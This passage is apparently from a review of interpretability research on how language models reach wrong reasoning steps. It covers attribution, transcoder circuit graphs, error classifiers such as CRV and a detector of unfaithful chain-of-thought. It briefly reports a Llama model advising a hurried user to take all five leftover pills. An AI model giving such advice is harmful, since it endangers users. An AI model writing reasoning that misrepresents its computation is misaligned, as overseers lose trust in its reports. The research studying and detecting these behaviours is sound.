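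φ_ij = ½ [g(i,j) − g(i) − g(j) + g(none)] + ½ [g(i,j,k) − g(i,k) − g(j,k) + g(k)]

Each bracket measures how far the joint effect of i and j exceeds the sum of their separate effects, first without k and then with it. The first bracket here is 0 and the second is about 4.39, so the index is about 2.20 for every pair. The index is positive when the premises complement each other and negative when they duplicate each other. It would be 0 for the model with independent effects.

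Duplication causes a different problem. If two retrieved passages both stated that Dee is older than Cal, removing either one might change nothing, and a method that removes one source at a time would give both a score of zero. ContextCite would divide the credit between them, but it would wrongly predict a drop when only one was missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that ContextCite's linear model fails in such cases, and recommend checking its predictions on runs it wasn't fitted to. Wei and colleagues list AttriCoT's linear equations and its removal of one unit at a time as limitations. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which averages each document's contribution over every order in which the documents could be added, acknowledges that documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap.

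Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, present a method that looks for joint effects directly. They illustrate the need for it with a film review that includes the phrase "never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although only the combination is positive. SPEX writes the model's output as a sum over sets of inputs:

f(m) = Σ_k (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k)

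Here m indicates which inputs remain, k is a set of inputs, and ⟨m,k⟩ is the number of inputs in that set that remain. The sign of each term switches depending on whether that number is even or odd. The coefficient F(k) measures how much the set matters. In the example about Dee, all eight sets have nonzero coefficients, about −1.65 for the empty set and 0.55 in absolute value for each of the others. If the same three premises were mixed with 1,000 irrelevant sentences, there would be 2^1003 possible sets, but still only eight with nonzero coefficients. SPEX uses techniques from error-correcting codes to find these eight without trying every possible set.

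SPEX was up to about 20% better than methods that score each input separately at predicting the effect of removing inputs. It was tested on three tasks that require combining parts of the input, including sentiment analysis and multi-document questions. The question-answering tasks used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. SPEX needs many more model runs than ContextCite, with tens of thousands for about 1,000 inputs at the paper's settings. A later version, *ProxySPEX* (2025), needs fewer runs.

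It is also unclear how well people can use the results. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that complex combinations of words are hard to interpret. The check against human judgment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several Wikipedia articles. It compared SPEX's combinations with a list of relevant text, which doesn't show how the parts should combine. *MaxShapley* (2025) adds that human judgments of relevance measure something different from a source's contribution to the answer.

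A perfect account of the joint effect would show that the model combined the premises about Ben, Cal and Dee. It still would not identify the mistake in step 2, because a model that correctly answered "cannot tell" would also have to combine them.

### When a passage works through an earlier step

Suppose the context gives a man's year of birth and the model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that ContextCite may trace the first sentence to the context but find no source for the second. When it scores the second sentence, the first is still in the response, so removing the original passage from the context has little effect. Many steps in a long chain of thought depend on earlier steps in this way, so researchers have to trace them back one at a time, as they do with AttriCoT's scores.

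*Tokengeist* (2026) automates this process for conversations, tracing a statement to earlier turns and then tracing those turns to their own sources. On a benchmark of 685 conversations and four open models, single-pass methods found 11% to 38% of the true sources, while recursive tracing found 82% to 94%. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that take images as well as text. It multiplies the scores along each path between two tokens and adds the products.

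Indirect tracing adds uncertainty. If each link in a five-link chain had an independent 90% chance of being correct, the whole chain would be correct only 59% of the time.

### Linking each step to its premises

A checker can also read the solution and work out what each step depends on logically. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* uses "premise" for any earlier statement that a step needs, including another step. The premises P_i of step s_i must meet two conditions:

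F(s_i | P_i) = 1

F(s_i | P_i without s_j) = 0 for every s_j in P_i

F is 1 if the statements are enough to verify the step and 0 if they are not. The premises must therefore be sufficient, and each must be necessary. For step 3 of the solution about Dee, the premises are steps 1 and 2. The definition doesn't fit step 2, because its conclusion doesn't follow from any set of earlier statements. In practice, a language model lists the statements that each step appears to use.

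The checker then judges each step's logic using only those statements. If a step's logic is sound but it relies on a wrong step, the system labels it an accumulation error. The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of steps that two checkers labelled correctly in genuinely wrong solutions from the grade-school set GSM8K.

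| Checker and text it reads | Correct steps | Steps with an error of their own | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, whole solution | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, premises only | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, whole solution | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

The large gain on accumulation errors comes partly from the procedure, which assigns that label by rule once it has found the original error. The gain on steps with their own errors is better evidence that hiding irrelevant text helps a checker. But both checkers also rejected more correct steps, and for a small checker this can outweigh the benefit. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on the harder MATH problems fell from 60.2% to 54.9%.

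The researchers also had GPT-4o plant errors in correct solutions. Given the whole solution, Llama-3.1-70B correctly labelled 77.0% of the steps in these solutions, but 58.4% of those in solutions that were already wrong. Benchmarks built from planted errors may therefore overstate how well checkers find natural errors. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels for all these tests. Two of the researchers reviewed 71 samples and disagreed with its premise labels in four and its error labels in five.

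These links show what a step should rest on, which may differ from what caused the model to write it. The same is true of references the model supplies itself, since it can quote a relevant sentence after settling on its answer for some other reason. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes two prompting methods, Chain-of-Citations and Chain-of-Quote, that require a reference or a direct quotation for each step. Both generally improved answers over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

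### A reasoning tree in the attention patterns

Early work looked for these dependencies inside the network. In 2023, Hou, Li and colleagues asked in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* whether models work through several steps internally or recall memorised answers. They represented correct reasoning as a tree, with the given statements as its leaves and the conclusion as its root, and tried to recover this tree from the model's attention patterns using a tool called MechanisticProbe.

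Hou and colleagues applied their probe to GPT-2 on the task of finding the k-th smallest number in a list, and to LLaMA on simple logic problems and school science questions. The probe detected information about the reasoning tree in the models' attention patterns for most examples. They took this as a sign that the models often reason in several steps. However, this information can be present without the model using it to produce the answer.

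Later research has relied less on attention alone. ContextCite got poor results with attention on Phi-3-mini, which is one reason for caution. *Thought Anchors* also found only a weak correlation between attention to a sentence and that sentence's effect on the final answer. Researchers now more often block or remove something and measure the effect, or trace contributions through the whole network instead of just its attention patterns.

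### Comparing the wrong token with a better one

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, trace contributions in this way to explain why a model preferred one wrong token to a better alternative. The quantity they explain is the difference between the two logits:

Δℓ = ℓ(t_tgt) − ℓ(t_con) = hᵀ (W[t_tgt] − W[t_con])

Here t_tgt is the wrong token and t_con is the alternative, or contrast token. h is the list of activations at the last position of the final layer, and W[t] is the list of weights that turns h into the logit for token t. Anything that raises both tokens' logits equally cancels out in their difference.

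A technique called layer-wise relevance propagation then divides Δℓ among the activations one layer back, and repeats this until it reaches the input. An activation's relevance is roughly its value multiplied by how sensitive Δℓ is to it:

R ≈ h ⊙ ∂Δℓ/∂h

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying corresponding entries. If Δℓ were 2x − y, with x = 3 and y = 4, x would have a relevance of 6 and y a relevance of −4, which add up to the difference of 2. Real networks aren't linear, so the method (a variant called AttnLRP) uses special rules for each type of component, and the relevance scores may not add up exactly to Δℓ. Positive relevance supports the wrong token, and negative relevance supports the contrast token. Tan and colleagues display the input scores as a heatmap and build attribution graphs that show how relevance moves between token positions from layer to layer.

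To choose each pair, they had to find the first token where the response went wrong. In the solution about Dee, this might be the "so" in "Dee is older than Cal, so Dee comes between Ben and Cal." If the model had written "but" instead, it could have continued with "she may be older or younger than Ana and Ben". Someone else might choose "between", because a clause that begins with "so" could still end correctly.

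Four language models each proposed which token was the first wrong one, and human annotators checked cases in which at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published agreement figures, at least two models chose the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens no more than three positions apart in 87% to 89%. To find the contrast token, the researchers first searched the model's ten most probable alternatives, then those of a larger model from the same family. If neither list contained a suitable token, they chose one themselves. The contrast token had to put the response back on a correct path, and Δℓ had to be greater than 1, which means the wrong token was more than 2.7 times as probable as the contrast token.

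Most failures did not yield a usable pair:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Failures | Usable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent, with long prompts | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

The models that produced these failures were small: Qwen3-4B for GAIA2 and Qwen3-0.6B for the rest. Except on EvalPlus, the most common reason a failure was unusable was that no single replacement token corrected the answer. The results therefore cover only failures that changing one token could fix, and these may have simpler causes than the rest. The case counts are also unclear, because the percentages imply about 55 usable cases for IFEval, 37 for MATH and 53 for EvalPlus, but an appendix described as covering all usable cases from these benchmarks has 21, 17 and 19.

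### Underweighted words

On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the input heatmap alone explained most of the usable cases. On all four benchmarks, the most common pattern was the model giving too little weight to a relevant token. In one case, the user asked for an itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction had no negative relevance, so it wasn't pushing the model towards the contrast token, "and", whereas it clearly was in the larger Qwen3-4B.

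In other failures, the model gave too much weight to an irrelevant token, and often too little to a relevant one. For some of these, the heatmap was unhelpful but the attribution graph was informative. In one example, the model had to repeat a request and then give its answer. The answer should have begun with a double angle bracket, but after repeating the request the model wrote "First", a word from the instructions. Relevance for the bracket rose sharply at layer 16 and briefly exceeded that for "First". Later layers contributed more to "First", and its final logit was 5.25 higher than the bracket's, which made it about 190 times as probable.

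The finding about underweighted tokens is partly a consequence of the method. The researchers chose only cases in which the wrong token had the higher logit, so the evidence for the right token must have had too little weight overall. Deciding which word should have counted for more takes judgment. Before discussing their criteria, the two annotators agreed on the pattern in 7 of 18 IFEval cases, 2 of 5 MATH cases and 7 of 12 EvalPlus cases. Afterwards they agreed in 20 of 24 cases, but all 24 were from EvalPlus.

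The comparison with larger models is more convincing. Tan and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B corrected most of the same IFEval failures. In the corrected cases, relevance shifted towards the right token in the instructions, in the rest of the request and in the answer so far, while in the uncorrected cases it barely differed between model sizes. This suggests that the larger models succeed partly because they give more weight to the instruction.

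The researchers also tested the scores by masking the highest-ranked input tokens in 60 failures. Masking an average of 1.7 tokens was enough to make the model rank another token above the wrong one, compared with 3.7 when a simpler gradient method ranked the tokens. This is good evidence that the ranked tokens influence the error, although the researchers didn't compare the results with masking random tokens. The new prediction may also be wrong. Masking can only remove a harmful influence, so it doesn't test whether the model would have succeeded if it had given more weight to a neglected instruction.

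### When no word in the prompt is to blame

The method did worst on MATH, where a substantial share of the usable cases remained unexplained even with an attribution graph. In one of them, Qwen3-0.6B had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is approximately 1.4, and then chose 0 as the next digit. The value is about 1.415, so the digit should have been 1. The model estimated the power incorrectly, although the prompt contained everything necessary and the model had not neglected an instruction or relied on a misleading passage. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining this error may require tracing individual neurons, because their graphs combine all the activations at each token position into a single number.

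In another MATH case, most of the relevance came from the marker that begins every input, and very little came from the reasoning in the text. The researchers interpret this as a bias within the model. But they exclude such markers when normalising their heatmaps, because attention heads often focus on them regardless of content. A high score for the marker is therefore weak evidence of any particular cause.

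*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found something similar on logic puzzles. Diffusion language models fill in and revise a whole response over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The study traced their answers back to the facts in each prompt and compared these facts with the chain that led to the correct answer. When the models failed, attribution still concentrated on the relevant facts rather than distractors. Where a model cited a different chain of facts from the correct one, the two chains received indistinguishable amounts of attribution, so some unhelpful facts did influence the answer. Even so, many of these models apparently drew on the right premises when they reached the wrong conclusion.

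## What does the model's internal computation look like when a step goes wrong?

Tan and colleagues' graphs combine all the activations at a token position into one number, so they can't separate the computations behind a wrong digit. Other researchers divide those activations into many features and trace how the features affect one another. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, statistics of the resulting graphs predicted wrong steps better than the model's own confidence did. Explaining why a particular step went wrong still required human interpretation, and the main study gives only two worked cases.

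### From a dense layer to named features

Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token position separately. The MLP has thousands of neurons, each of which applies a simple non-linear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. A concept such as multiplication usually involves many neurons, so a list of the active ones is hard to interpret.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed a more readable substitute. A transcoder is a wider network that learns to produce the same output as the MLP from the same input, but with only a few of its units active at a time. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained one for every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In outline, each transcoder calculates:

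z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc))

MLP(h) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the list of activations entering the MLP, z is the list of features, and the W and b terms are learned weights. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest entries. Here h has 4,096 entries and z has 131,072, of which at most 128 can be active, or about one in a thousand. Training on 10 billion tokens of web text reduces the gap between the two sides of the second line, while the language model stays unchanged. Other transcoders, such as those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), penalize the size of z to keep most features inactive.

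Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more probable. If a feature responds to "times", "product" and "multiply", they might call it a multiplication feature. These names are interpretations. The features may also be less of an improvement on neurons than they seem. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

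### Drawing the graph for one step

Once a model's computation runs through features, researchers can calculate how much each one contributes to later features and to the next token. Attention complicates this because the attention patterns themselves depend on the activations. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, handles this by fixing the attention patterns at the values they had for the prompt in question. Each contribution is then a simple product:

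A_s→t = a_s w_s→t

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature s, and w_s→t is its linear effect on the target t. For example, a multiplication feature with an activation of 6 and an effect of 0.5 on the logit for "Multiply" adds 3 to that logit. If an addition feature contributes −1, the two together raise the logit by 2, which multiplies the odds of "Multiply" by about 7.4.

The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the most probable next tokens and error nodes, which represent the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Zhao and colleagues built their graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library, and allowed at most 4,096 features and ten candidate tokens in each. They then pruned each graph to the nodes and edges that carried most of the influence on the logits, for example 80%. If five features carried 50%, 25%, 10%, 10% and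 5% of the influence, the first three would be enough to reach 80%.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows how the model used the information that attention delivered, but not why attention delivered it. In the example about Ana and Dee, a graph might show that information about Ben reached the word "Dee" and supported the false ranking, but it would not show why the model attended to Ben there.

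### Four stages of verification

Zhao and colleagues, who worked mainly at Meta, call their method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). They released it in October 2025 and revised the paper in February 2026. It works in four stages:

1. Replace the model's MLPs with transcoders.
2. Build an attribution graph for each step of the chain of thought.
3. Summarise each graph as a list of statistics.
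4. Train a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step is wrong.

The statistics come in three groups. Global statistics include the number of active features and the probability of the most likely next token. Node statistics describe how strongly features are active, how much influence they have and which layers they belong to. Topological statistics describe the graph's shape, such as how densely its nodes are connected and how short the path is from the input to the output. The classifier uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

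The researchers tested CRV on Boolean expressions such as "not (False or True)", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and grade-school problems from GSM8K. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, which is the chance that a method ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one.

| | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
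| Steps labelled wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC of CRV | 75.87 | 92.47 | 70.17 |
| AUROC of the best other method | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |
| Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of wrong ones | 79.17% | 37.09% | 79.61% |

After CRV, the best method on Boolean logic was the probability of the most likely token, and on the other two datasets it was an "energy" score, also calculated from the logits. Neither requires labelled examples, whereas CRV does. But two simpler classifiers trained on the model's raw activations scored only 53 to 56, so training alone doesn't account for CRV's lead.

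### Few errors and many false alarms

An alarm is less useful when errors are rare, and AUROC doesn't reflect this. Take 10,000 arithmetic steps, of which 120 are wrong. A threshold that catches 114 of them also flags about 3,660 correct steps, so the precision, the share of flagged steps that are wrong, is only 3%. For Boolean logic, the same calculation gives about one wrong step for every 400 flagged.

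A stricter threshold raises precision but misses more errors. Zhao and colleagues summarise this trade-off with the area under the precision–recall curve, which roughly averages precision over every possible share of errors caught. CRV scored 28.92% on arithmetic, 14.3% on GSM8K and 0.97% on Boolean logic. Random guessing would score close to the share of wrong steps, which is about 1.2%, 6.5% and 0.25%. CRV did much better than chance, particularly on arithmetic, but most of the steps it flags would still be correct at most thresholds.

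The labels also limit what the scores mean. For the two synthetic datasets, a larger Llama model judged each step, and a program checked whether the simplified expression still had the right value. The researchers kept only the steps on which both methods agreed, and they cut each solution off after its first wrong step. Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers to about 3,900 of the Boolean expressions with five or more operators, yet the dataset contains only about 250 wrong Boolean steps, so the filter must have left out the errors in most of the failed solutions. The researchers acknowledge that the filter was more likely to remove ambiguous errors. CRV's results on these tasks therefore apply mainly to errors that are easy to label.

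The GSM8K labels came from the judge alone and seem to have the opposite problem. The model got 319 of the 1,319 test problems wrong, but the judge labelled about 577 steps as wrong. If each solution contributed at most one of these steps, as the cut-off rule requires, at least 258 of the 1,000 correct solutions, or about a quarter, contained a step labelled wrong. The figure in ProcessBench was only 3.5%, though for other models' solutions, and a gap this large suggests that many of the steps labelled wrong were sound.

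### Different errors on different tasks

If faulty reasoning had one characteristic pattern inside the model, a classifier trained on one task should also work on another. Zhao and colleagues tested every combination:

| Trained on | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
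| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |

The classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, below the energy score's 62.55. The classifier trained on GSM8K scored 45.77 on Boolean logic, so given a correct step and a wrong one, it was slightly more likely to rank the correct one as more suspicious. Classifiers transferred somewhat better between Boolean logic and arithmetic, perhaps because both tasks involve simplifying nested expressions in a similar format.

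The researchers conclude that errors on different tasks leave different patterns. The results fit this conclusion, but the classifiers may also have learned how graphs look for a particular kind of text. Either way, the results show no general signature of a faulty inference that researchers could look for in an unfamiliar problem.

Zhao and colleagues also reduced each graph's statistics to two dimensions and plotted them. Wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones, and some regions contained only correct steps. They call many of the errors "near misses" that resemble valid computations, and the regions without errors a "zone of computational integrity". The near-miss idea is plausible, since a model that multiplies too early still multiplies in the normal way. The idea of an error-free zone needs more evidence, because correct steps outnumber wrong ones by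 14 to 1 on GSM8K and by much more on the other tasks, and a group that much larger will usually cover more of the plot by chance.

### Does the shape of the graph matter?

On arithmetic, the strength and location of active features contributed more to CRV's success than how they were connected. CRV's AUROC was 92.47 with all the statistics and 90.89 without the topological ones, which describe the graph's shape. It was 89.62 without the global statistics and 88.31 without the node statistics.

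The graph's timing is another reason for caution. By default, CRV draws the graph at the last token of the step, so it traces the model's prediction of what comes next, after the model has already written the error. Drawing the graph at the end of the previous step instead lowered AUROC to 85.95 on arithmetic and 68.66 on Boolean logic, but barely changed it on GSM8K, where it was 70.32. Much of the signal is therefore present before the model writes the wrong step. It could reflect an early stage of the error or the difficulty of the problem.

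On arithmetic, CRV outperformed the other methods at each length tested (five, seven and ten operators), so it was not just picking out the longer expressions. But its classifier may partly be detecting late steps, if errors tend to come late in a solution. Every token adds its own active features, so later steps tend to have more of them in total, and this total was one of the statistics that best distinguished wrong steps on GSM8K.

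### How 105 became 147

Zhao and colleagues made predictions and, in two cases, also intervened. In the first case, Llama had to evaluate 7*((5+9)+7). The table shows its three steps before and after the intervention.

| Step | Original run | With one feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| 2 | 7 × 14 = 98 | 14 + 7 = 21 |
| 3 | 98 + 7 = 105 | 7 × 21 = 147 |

The original answer was wrong because the model multiplied before it had finished the outer bracket. CRV flagged step 2, and the classifier's most important statistics pointed to an unusually active feature in one of the last layers. The researchers identified it as feature 91814 in the final layer, which they associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to the point of failure and held that feature at zero. The model then added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer.

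In the second case, the expression was −(5+(4*9)). The model correctly reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. The researchers guessed that the model had failed to treat the minus sign as multiplication by −1. When they strengthened a multiplication feature just before this step, the model multiplied −1 by 41 and answered −41.

These repairs are better evidence of a cause than any correlation between graph statistics and errors, because they show that the features can change what the model writes, and in the direction their names suggest. The first repair also identifies an immediate cause of the error, which is that the multiplication feature was too active where the model should have added.

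But this explanation is shallow, because a feature in the final layer acts almost directly on the next token. Setting it to zero may do little more than make the model less likely to write "Multiply". The explanation also doesn't cover why the feature was active before the bracket was complete. The repaired solution still multiplies 7 by 21 in step 3, so either the researchers had stopped setting the feature to zero by then or the model can multiply without it.

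Two successful cases also don't show how often the method works. The researchers chose the features by hand and don't report a success rate over a larger set of errors, how often the same change would spoil a correct step, or whether changing some other feature would have worked as well. They rightly call the first repair a proof of concept, not a general solution.

### Shallow graphs when retrieval fails

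Work on retrieved passages relies more on the shape of the graph. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several passages. They drew graphs for 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each dataset. They combined all the features at each token position and layer into one node, so the graphs show how information moves between tokens but not which concepts are involved.

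| Property of the graph | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Longest path along the arrows | Longer | Shorter |
| Connections per node, and overall density | Higher | Lower |
| Groups of three nodes with no connections | Fewer | More |
| Groups of three in which two nodes point to the third | More | Fewer |
| Highest importance of any single node | Lower | Higher |

The researchers measure importance with PageRank, which gives a node a high score if other important nodes point to it. They conclude that the model's computation is shallower, sparser and more reliant on a few central nodes when its answer is wrong than when it is right. The model also used the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, more when it answered correctly. The differences were similar in Qwen3 8B.

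The pattern is consistent across the three datasets, but these are all similar question-answering tasks, so the result doesn't contradict CRV's poor transfer between tasks. Several explanations also fit the same shapes. For instance, if wrong answers tended to be shorter, that alone could make their longest paths shorter. It is also unclear how to interpret individual measures. Guo and colleagues define a branching group as two nodes that point to a third, which would mean that information is merging, but in discussing their results they treat the same measure as evidence that information spreads out to several places.

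In a second experiment, the researchers built 667 MuSiQue prompts that mixed helpful passages with distracting ones, and measured how strongly different parts of the text influenced one another. The words of the question influenced one another more strongly when the model was right, especially in the first eight layers. When it was wrong, more influence went directly from the question to parts of the answer that matched the passages. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the model using passages that superficially resemble the question before it has understood the question.

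They tested this by changing the model's attention while it answered. In the early layers, they multiplied attention between the words of the question by 1.5 and attention to the passages by 0.5. In the later layers, they multiplied attention from the question to the generated text by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 questions.

This modestly supports their account. The 667 questions appear to be the same ones in which they had found the pattern, and they report no comparison with equally large changes to other parts of the attention. Most of the wrong answers also stayed wrong. The change would help when the model attended too little to the question, but probably not when it interpreted the question correctly and then drew an invalid conclusion.

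Guo and colleagues also trained a detector on the graphs. On average, it was 11.53% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was correct. They didn't compare it with stronger detectors, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the graphs.

### Comparing the graph with the written step

A graph could also help to show whether the written reasoning describes what the model did. If step 2 were unfaithful, correcting its logic would reveal little about the source of the wrong "yes". Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, published a method for detecting this in May 2026, called CIE-Scorer:

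1. In each sentence, select a few tokens about which the model was uncertain and whose replacement changes what follows.
2. Build a small attribution graph around those tokens, and compress it into a list of numbers.
3. Make a second list for the sentence from the model's activations at layer 15, to represent the written reasoning.
4. Arrange each set of lists into a graph of the whole solution, with one node per sentence.
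5. Measure the distance between the two graphs.

Selecting tokens makes the method much cheaper than CRV, which traces every token position. It reduced peak memory use by about half. The distance, known as the Fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance, is:

FGW = min_π Σ_i,j,k,l [ α (A₁(i,j) − A₂(k,l))² + (1 − α) ‖X₁(i) − X₂(k)‖² ] π_ik π_jl

X₁(i) is the list of numbers for sentence i in the first graph, and A₁(i,j) is the strength of its connection to sentence j. X₂ and A₂ are the same for the second graph. The matching π pairs sentences in one graph with sentences in the other and can split a sentence between several partners. The first term compares connections, the second compares content, and α sets the balance between them. If the distance is large even under the best matching, the method classifies the reasoning as unfaithful.

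Shen and colleagues tested this on solutions by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Accuracy was 69% on logic questions, 78% on questions that invite common misconceptions, 77% on algebra and 78% on biomedical questions. A language model that judged the written text reached 52.9%, 61.1%, 73.7% and 70.2%, in the same order. CRV scored 68% on the misconception questions and 63% on algebra, and ran out of memory on the other two sets.

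These are clear improvements, but the distance measures faithfulness only indirectly. Both graphs come from the model's own activations, so neither is an independent reading of what the text means. The researchers also trained the system to make the distance small for solutions labelled faithful and large for the others. The system is therefore a classifier trained on human labels, and the labellers had to look for visible signs of unfaithfulness.

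A faithful step can still be wrong. If the model internally placed Dee between Ben and Cal, CIE-Scorer should classify step 2 as faithful. That score would justify looking for the cause of the inference, but it would not identify the cause.

### Labelling the graph automatically

Even a pruned graph can contain hundreds of nodes, and in most studies people have to work out what each one does. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this work. For each node, it calculates which input tokens activated the node and which output tokens the node made more or less probable. It then groups nodes that are similar in both respects. A language model proposes several descriptions of each group, and a second model uses each description to predict the group's measured effects. ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with those effects.

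The researchers traced individual neurons instead of transcoder features, since earlier work by some of them had found that circuits of neurons can be just as sparse. Their main test was the well-studied question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When the researchers set a group of neurons that ADAG had labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero, the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. When they instead set a group related to capital cities to zero, the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Both changes are expected if the model first finds the state and then its capital.

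On eight groups that people had already identified, ADAG's descriptions of the inputs scored 0.774 on average, and an expert's scored 0.779. For the outputs, ADAG's descriptions scored 0.812 and the expert's scored 0.648. The comparison probably favours ADAG, because it could choose the best of 20 descriptions using the same kind of score that the comparison used.

ADAG has also helped explain why one prompt sometimes leads the same Llama model to tell a hurried user to take all five of their leftover pills. ADAG found a group of 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" and steer the model towards safer advice. Setting those neurons to zero raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%. Across 150 versions of the prompt, the model tended to give harmful advice more often when the group's influence was weaker.

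Arora and colleagues didn't test ADAG on invalid reasoning, but it could address a weakness that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in CRV, whose classifier uses totals and averages, not the meanings of individual features. With labelled groups, a classifier could detect whether "add" or "multiply" was active when the expression called for addition, which would come closer to explaining the error than a measure of density does.

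### Is it still the same model?

All the transcoder graphs describe a replacement model, so they explain an error only to the extent that the replacement matches the original. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says attribution graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's internal steps. Anthropic's own replacements for an 18-layer model used cross-layer transcoders, which read the activations at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of all later ones. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, notes on the Anthropic paper, the largest replacement's most probable next token matched the original model's on only 50% of prompts.

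If the replacement model had an independent 50% chance of matching the original model at each token, it would reproduce a ten-token step about once in 1,000 attempts. Error nodes reduce this problem for any single graph by adding back what the transcoders missed, so the graph can reproduce the original model's output. But error nodes have no interpretation, so when a large share of the influence passes through them, the graph leaves that share of the computation unexplained.

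This matters particularly for wrong steps because transcoders learn from ordinary text and may reproduce the model least well when it does something unusual. One of CRV's statistics is the influence of the error nodes, so its classifier could partly be detecting places where the transcoders fit badly. A bad fit might be a useful warning sign, but it wouldn't explain the cause of the mistake.

Zhao and colleagues show that their transcoders' training loss levelled off, but they don't report how often the replacement's output matches Llama's. Training the transcoders further on chat conversations barely changed CRV's scores, so the classifier isn't very sensitive to that choice of training data. This doesn't show that the replacement makes the same mistakes as Llama. If the replacement would have written "14 + 7 = 21" where Llama wrote "7 × 14 = 98", its features could not fully explain the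 error, and the rest of the explanation would be in the error nodes.

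## Which internal mechanisms are known to produce wrong steps?

Zhao and colleagues' two repairs each explained a single wrong step, but other researchers have looked for mechanisms that produce a whole class of errors. The best evidence concerns questions that combine two facts, where moving a model's own activations to an earlier layer can correct between a third and two-thirds of its errors. For arithmetic, there are plausible accounts of how models miscalculate and why they then overlook the mistake. For logical deduction, researchers know much more about what produces correct steps than about what produces wrong ones.

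### Two facts that the model fails to combine

Completing "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" requires two facts, that John Lennon performed *Imagine* and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Lennon the bridge entity. Lennon's name isn't in the prompt, so a model that answers without a chain of thought has to work out the bridge entity in its activations.

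Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they collected between 202 and 595 two-fact questions that the model got wrong even though it answered a separate question about each fact correctly. They also tried to remove questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as replying "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of *Imagine* is".

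To find out when the bridge appears, the researchers used Patchscopes, a technique that copies the activations from one position and layer into a different prompt, which leads the model to describe what they represent. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the activations contained the bridge. The bridge generally appeared in the early layers at the word "Imagine", and the final answer appeared in later layers at the end of the prompt.

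This order suggests a way to fail. Each layer runs only once per token, and different layers store different knowledge. If the model works out "John Lennon" only after the layers that could supply his spouse, it has no way to go back to them. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching:

1. Run the prompt and record the activations at one position in a later layer.
2. Run the same prompt again and insert those activations at the same position in an earlier layer.
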